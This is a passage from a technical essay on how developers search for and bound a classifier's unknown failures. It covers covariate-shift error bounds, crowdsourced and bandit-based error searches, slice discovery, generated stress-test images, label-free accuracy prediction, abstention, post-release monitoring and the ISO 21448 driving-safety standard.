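The labelled data and the unlabelled pictures from use are the same in both worlds, so any training method produces the same model in both, and any audit of that data gives the same result. But the model's error rates on dark pictures in the two worlds must add up to 100%, so in at least one world it gets half or more of the dark pictures wrong. Collecting more light pictures, or more unlabelled dark ones, doesn't change this.

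The second world is absurd for cats and dogs, because everyone knows that an animal stays the same when the light goes out. That knowledge isn't in the data, so a developer who relies on it is making an assumption, although a very good one. A developer can be less sure that a shadow on an X-ray means the same thing at a hospital that treats different patients.

Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál made this kind of argument precise in a second paper from 2010. They considered covariate shift, in which the correct label for each input stays the same, and proved that this isn't enough for learning to succeed without labels from use. Learning can fail if the input distributions differ too much, even when a good model for both exists. It can also fail if no such model exists, even when the input distributions are similar as measured by d.

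With a stronger assumption, a guarantee can be very simple. Suppose that correct labels stay the same and that no kind of input becomes more than w times as common in use as in the test. Each kind of input can then contribute at most w times as much error as before, so

error in use ≤ w × error at the source

This combines with the rule of three. A test of 10,000 inputs with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate, so if w is 10, the bound in use is 0.3%. For the dark photographs, w is 20 and the test error was 5%, so the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. If a kind of input occurs in use but can't occur in the test, no finite value of w is large enough.

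A tester can also assume that shifted accuracy has a straight-line relationship with standard accuracy. But the tester can't tell from standard accuracy alone whether that relationship will hold for a new shift, and it did not hold for the tumour slides.

A developer can replace some of these assumptions with labelled data from use. If a model correctly handles all 300 inputs drawn at random from its users, its error rate on their inputs is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, however different those inputs are from the original test. That result holds only for the period the sample came from. A sample of 300 would also have only a 1.5% chance of including any input from the slice that makes up 1 in 20,000.

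## Methods that search for unknown failures, and how many they find

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so researchers have developed methods that look for them directly. In some, people think of inputs that will fool a model, and in others an algorithm chooses, groups or generates the inputs. The numbers of failures these methods find are hard to compare because each team counted something different.

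### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues calculated how many random web pages someone would have to read to find one that a hate-speech filter had missed. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 web pages contain hate speech. If the filter misses 5% of those, the reader would have to check about 20,000 pages to find one miss, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter had wrongly flagged.

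They paid online workers to look for the pages the filter missed instead. In the first version, workers got one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the filter got wrong. But they had to wait minutes or hours for other people to check each page, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The team then showed them the filter's answer immediately. Workers began collecting harmless pages that the filter had flagged, which were easy to find, and some submitted random pages and always said the filter was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of mistake, and the bonus rose with the filter's confidence in its wrong answer.

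For comparison, the team had people inspect a sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence, which finds more errors than a simple random sample.

| Filter | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The workers' advantage is probably smaller than it looks. They saw the filter's answer before submitting, so they could drop pages that it got right, and nobody counted those. The kind of error they found is more impressive, since in a quarter of the errors the filter had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. A new classifier trained on some of the workers' pages could sort the rest well, which shows that the errors had something in common. It did badly on the errors from the sample, so the two methods were finding different kinds of error.

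People can only find failures that they think to look for. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* tries to guide their search by learning simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions. The method shows workers a rule and asks them for counterexamples. If the model has learned "light fur means cat", a worker might quickly think of a white poodle.

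The approach has also been useful for photographs. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge that rewarded people for finding pictures that leading classifiers got wrong. The pictures came from Open Images, a large public collection.

### Guided search as a bandit problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues had an algorithm choose the inputs, so people only had to label them. The algorithm needs a set of unlabelled inputs that the model has confidently put in one class, such as "cat", and a limit on how many labels people will supply. It doesn't need access to the model's training data or parameters.

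The first step sorts the inputs into groups with similar features and similar model confidence. Each group has a short description, such as a combination of image patches that its members share. If the model has learned to label white animals as cats, the white dogs should end up in one or two groups.

The second step decides which group to check next. This is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. The algorithm checks one input from each group, then repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

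average reward so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of checks in that group and N is the number in all groups. A confident error earns a reward of 1, less a small charge for the label. The second term is a bonus for groups that the search has hardly explored.

Suppose there are two groups and labels are free. The search has found 5 errors in 20 checks of group A and 1 in 4 checks of group B. Both groups have an error rate of 0.25, but the bonus is 0.56 for A and 1.26 for B, so the search checks group B next. The full method also gives less weight to a group's old results as the search uses up that group's members.

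In one experiment, all the dogs in the training photographs were black and all the cats were other colours. The search concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely checked white cats, which the model had learned to recognise. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured success by regret, the reward lost compared with an ideal search that always picks the best group. Their way of choosing groups had the lowest regret on three of four datasets and came close to the lowest on the fourth. Regret is useful for comparing searches, but it doesn't measure the share of the model's confident errors that the search found.

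The method can do better than a blind search only if errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the blind spots by removing certain examples from the training data, so clusters were likely.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the reward is the same for a new kind of error as for a near-copy of an old one. On the pet photographs, the first five errors found by an ideal bandit were mostly striped tabbies near a cage. Bansal and Weld instead reward a set of errors for how well it covers the whole collection. An input is covered to the extent that it resembles an error already found, so a second tabby near a cage adds very little.

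### When confidence already predicts the errors

Both searches counted a wrong prediction as an unknown unknown if the model's confidence was above 65%. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that a well-calibrated model should be wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes at 65% confidence, so a search could find many "unknown unknowns" just by checking predictions slightly above the threshold. On all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets, checking the least confident predictions first scored higher than their method on their own coverage measure.

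Maurer and Bennette proposed a measure that allows for this, the standardized discovery ratio:

ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over all the predictions checked

A search that checks 50 predictions, each with 80% confidence, should find 10 errors on average if the model's confidence is accurate. The ratio of errors found to errors expected is 1 if the search finds 10 errors and 3 if it finds 30.

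Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, used the ratio to compare five searches after recalibrating each classifier's confidence. On pets and shoes, the bandit search and the coverage search scored about 1, no better than random sampling. On faces they scored nearly 2, but so did random sampling. The team had converted the test photographs to greyscale, which made the model overconfident in general.

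Their own search did better. For each image, it finds the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction and compares its size with what is typical at that confidence. People then label the images whose predictions were unusually easy to change. On the pet photographs, the search reached a ratio of about 4 after 20 checks, though this fell to a little over 2 after 50. Many of the errors it found were on photographs of dogs with light fur or on a light background, which matches the gap in the training data. The method saves human effort but takes a lot of computing, because it has to attack every image in the collection.

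I think the criticism is right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence and all 100 of its errors are on white dogs. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a search that located the white dogs would find 50 errors in 50 checks, a ratio of 10. A ratio near 1 suggests that the search hasn't located a blind spot. A ratio above 1 is informative only when compared with the ratio for a random sample, as the faces show.

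### Slice discovery: clustering the errors and naming the clusters

Slice discovery starts from inputs that already have labels, so the errors are known, and looks for what they have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. A model trained on pairs of inputs and text, such as CLIP, turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers.
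2. A clustering algorithm groups inputs that have similar embeddings and also similar labels and predictions. Photographs of empty sky that a classifier labelled "bird" would form one group.
3. Because the same model can embed text, the method can look for words whose embedding matches the group, such as "sky".

The Domino paper measures how many failures its method finds, using 1,235 test cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had at least one known slice, or subset of the data, on which the model did badly. Some slices were rare in training, some lacked a cue that usually went with the label, and others had many wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%.

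So the best method of 2022 missed nearly two thirds of the slices, even though every case contained one. A miss is not always a complete failure, because the method may have found another slice on which the trained model was weak. But the rare slices in these tests still made up 1% to 10% of their class. A slice that makes up 1 in 20,000 inputs would have too few members in most test sets to form a cluster. Domino also assumes that its labelled data comes from the same distribution as the training data.

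A person still has to look at each cluster and work out what is wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can do this. The researchers showed 15 participants groups of photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object. Some groups came from Domino or a similar method called PlaneSpot, and others contained random errors. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly. For each description, the researchers collected up to 40 new matching photographs and measured the model's accuracy on them.

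Participants' descriptions were correct more often with the two algorithms than with random errors. But a group that looked coherent did not reliably indicate a real weakness. The number of pictures in a group that matched a participant's description was not significantly related to whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same group differently.

This can happen because the groups contain mostly errors. Suppose that 16 of the 20 missed stop signs in a group are in snow. The model could still find 380 of the 400 snowy stop signs in the whole collection, an accuracy of 95%. Anyone who acted on the obvious description, "the model fails in snow", might spend months collecting snowy photographs unnecessarily.

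*GH-ESD* (2025), from a team at Apple, includes the missing check. A language model proposes explanations for the errors, a vision-language model finds the objects that fit each explanation, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among those objects.

A good description of a failure can also help repair it. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) had people or GPT-3.5 explain a text classifier's confident errors, guess at related errors nobody had found, and write new training examples for both. After retraining, the number of confident errors fell by 22% on average with GPT-3.5's examples and by 16% with people's, so most remained. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

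### Generated tests and the Goldilocks method

All the algorithmic searches so far look through a fixed collection. An image generator can produce pictures that no collection contains. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, use one to make test images that differ more from the originals than an adversarial perturbation does, but less than a change to sketches or cartoons. For a photograph of a dragonfly, one round goes like this:

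1. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, receives the caption "a photo of a dragonfly" and writes ten variations. Each adds another object, changes the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting.
2. A second language model scores how surprising each caption is, and the program discards the strangest.
3. An image generator draws one picture for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector discards pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly.
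5. A ResNet-50 classifies the rest, and the program keeps the picture on which it does worst.

The winning caption then goes back to the first step, for up to three rounds. One dragonfly was first "against a blurred pond background", then "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets", then "perched on a porcelain teacup".

Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and by about 23% on questions about pictures. In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after the first round, 49.5% after the second and 24.0% after the third. The four included the ResNet-50 used to choose the pictures, but the other three also did badly, so these failures transfer to other models. Models trained to resist perturbations or corruptions did no better than ordinary ones.

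The method is bound to produce some drop in accuracy, because each round keeps the worst of up to ten pictures. A model that gets 95% of such pictures right, with independent errors, would still get at least one wrong in 40% of sets of ten. The drop therefore doesn't measure how often the model fails on dragonflies in unusual places.

Some of the "errors" may also be correct answers. In a check with seven people, participants could not see the labelled object in 79 (16%) of the roughly 494 pictures that the detector had passed. These pictures were made without the detector step, so the share in the finished test sets may differ. It could easily be higher, because picking the hardest picture favours mislabelled ones, as it did when researchers filtered ImageNet.

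Added objects are a bigger problem. They caused most of the drop in accuracy, and across six models, the hardest addition was most often a hot-air balloon. ImageNet has a balloon class, so a classifier that labels a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon as "balloon" has correctly identified an object in it, but the answer counts as an error. Sivakumar and colleagues did not correct the scores for this, but they may be able to work out how often it happened, because they asked people whether they could see the labelled object, the model's answer or both.

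None of these pictures is a natural adversarial example under the definition used so far, because nobody photographed them. Models lose less than 1% in accuracy on plain generated pictures of ImageNet classes, so the edited pictures are evidently hard for some reason other than being synthetic. That is a reason to relax the definition, but a natural adversarial example must also be something that a model could encounter in ordinary use, which rules out a dragonfly surrounded by planets. The prompt in the first round specified edits that were "unusual yet physically plausible". In later rounds, which produced the planets, it specified only something "highly distinct", and the filter for strange captions didn't remove the planets.

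Generated pictures are more useful for suggesting what to photograph. If models fail on generated pictures of a dragonfly on a teacup, a tester can put insects on teacups and photograph them. A photograph that the models also fail on would be a natural adversarial example by any definition.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a search, so several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs without them.

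One method uses a confidence threshold to predict a model's accuracy on new inputs. A developer chooses the threshold so that, on labelled validation data, the share of predictions with higher confidence equals the model's accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy, the threshold might be 0.62. If 78% of predictions on the new inputs have confidence above 0.62, the method predicts 78% accuracy.

Another method uses agreement between models. The developer runs several models on the new inputs and counts how often they give the same answer. On many shifts, agreement follows a straight line much as accuracy does, so the developer can measure the line for agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

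In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 models. For each dataset, they measured how closely a method's ranking of the models matched the correct order, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. They called a method effective if it scored above 0.7.

| Shifted test | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
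|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| A subgroup of chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The last three rows are subgroups for which a cue that usually predicts the label is misleading. In the training photographs for the hair-colour task, for instance, most blond people were women. A model that relies on this pattern will classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence, so its confidence gives no warning. Agreement between models can also fail to reveal the error, because models that have learned the same shortcut will give the same wrong answer.

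The misleading cue seems to matter more than the division into subgroups. When Yu and colleagues divided another dataset by category, without such a cue, the five methods they tried had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The hair-colour result is rough because it comes from 30 models and 180 photographs, but the pattern is the same in all three datasets.

The ten methods did best on small pictures with artificial corruptions such as blur, where nine were effective. At most half were effective on newly collected sets of similar photographs, and the methods did worst on the hidden subgroups that a developer most needs to find. On ImageNet-A, the only effective method checks whether a model's answer stays the same when a program slightly alters the picture. That method did no better than the others on the subgroups with misleading cues. Even a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the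 predicted accuracy is close to the true accuracy.

### Abstention and out-of-distribution detection

A system can also check for likely failures during use. The simplest method is abstention, where the model passes a case to a person if its confidence is too low. Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, and 400 of them are among the 1,500 predictions with the lowest confidence. Sending those 1,500 to people leaves 100 errors in 8,500 automatic answers, which lowers the error rate of the automatic answers from 5% to about 1.2%.

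Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the usual arrangement for a cat classifier, in which a person checks a photograph only if the model is unsure about it. This misses the unknown unknowns, which are errors the model makes with confidence. No confidence threshold would have caught the hate-speech pages that the filter passed with 100% confidence. Abstention also relies on the person being right, and a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

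An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is, and the system rejects inputs with high scores. Some detectors use the model's confidence, as in the tests on ImageNet-O, and others measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. Detectors work best on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs that resemble the training data are much harder to detect, like the fur seals that Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector almost always accepted.

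It is no longer clear what a detector should reject when models are trained on much of the web. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that it is impossible to verify that a vision-language model has never seen a class, because outsiders can't inspect the training data and the range of possible classes has no clear limit. They note that research has been moving from detecting new classes to detecting failures, whatever their cause.

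Their own test uses familiar objects that are easy to overlook or have an unusual form. They took public photographs with labelled objects, had models similar to CLIP score how well each object's name matched the picture, and collected the objects that scored badly, which people then checked. The hard part of the test has about 18,000 yes-or-no questions about cases that several scoring models flagged, and an easier part has about 22,000 about cases that only some flagged. All ten vision-language models they tested did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary ones.

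This is good evidence that common objects still cause errors, but "out-of-distribution" overstates the difference. A cup in the corner of a street scene is an everyday sight and common in web photographs. The set is closer to ImageNet-A, since its items were selected because models scored low on them. The questions also test whether a model can recognise the object, not whether it can tell that it might be wrong, which a guard would need.

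### Monitoring after release

A developer who can't catch every failure as it happens can still look for patterns afterwards. They can easily track the mix of inputs, the share of low-confidence answers or the rate at which two models disagree. These measures would show that a doorbell camera has started to record more dark scenes, but they would probably miss a shortcut that produces confident mistakes, for the same reasons that the label-free methods failed on blond men.

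To find those failures, somebody has to label a sample. If people check 300 random predictions a week and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, they should see about 15 errors a week instead of about 3, which is hard to miss. But if the model always fails on a slice that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, an example from that slice will appear in the sample only about once every 33 weeks. Complaints and incident reports may reveal the failure sooner, as they did with Waymo and school buses, but only if someone notices it.

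A sensible plan would split the labelling budget between a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, and examples chosen by one of the search methods, which are more likely to reveal new failures. The two sets need separate records, because combining their errors would make the error rate look higher than it is.

### How ISO 21448 deals with unknown hazards

The driving-safety standard ISO 21448 combines searching, guarding and monitoring in one process. It covers hazards that arise although no part of the car has broken, such as a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It divides driving scenarios into four groups:

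| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles these as intended | Engineers must remove the hazard or reduce the risk |
| Unknown | Harmless, but nobody has confirmed it | Engineers must search for these |

Engineers begin by describing what the system should do and where it may operate. They then list ways it could behave dangerously and the conditions that could trigger that behavior, such as low sun or a faded lane marking. For each known hazard, they improve the system or restrict its use, for example by keeping it off certain roads, and test whether the change worked.

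Unknown hazardous scenarios need a different kind of testing, because nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of. Engineers look for them with long drives on public roads, simulations that combine conditions at random, and studies of accidents and near misses. Once they find one, they deal with it as they do with other known hazards. They keep looking after release, using reports from cars on the road.

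Finding a scenario doesn't make the car safer until somebody fixes the problem, and a fix can create new unknown scenarios, as a software update did for Waymo. Following the standard also doesn't reveal how many unknown hazards remain. The standard requires the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, using evidence that has the limits of any finite test. The argument is weak if testing keeps finding new hazards at the same rate, and becomes stronger as they get rare, but only for the kinds of road and weather tested.

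### What a search that found nothing supports

When a random sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The rule doesn't apply to a search, because a search does not pick its inputs at random. If a search finds no failures, a developer's conclusions depend on how likely it was to find one if any existed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weak slice, and runs a method that finds such slices 36% of the time, as Domino did. If the method finds nothing, and would also have found nothing in a sound model, then

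chance that a slice exists = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) = 39%

The search has lowered the chance from 50% to 39%. To lower it to 5%, the method would have to find about 95% of such slices. Running a second method helps, but less so if both use similar embeddings, since they are likely to miss the same slices. The 36% also leaves out whether a person can recognise what a cluster means, so a team using the tool could find a smaller share.

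Few developers know what share of faults their own search detects, but they can estimate it by planting some. They could train a copy of the model on data with no white dogs, or with mislabelled night scenes, then ask colleagues who don't know about the change to run the search. If the colleagues find 7 of 10 planted faults, the detection rate for faults of that kind is roughly 70%. Faults that nobody would think of planting may be harder to find, so the estimate is probably too high for the failures that matter most.

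A defensible claim would be something like "we used 500 labels to search 50,000 photographs from last year's customers with a method that found 7 of 10 planted faults, and we found no others". This is much narrower than "the model has no blind spots" and applies to only one version of a system, but another team can check it.
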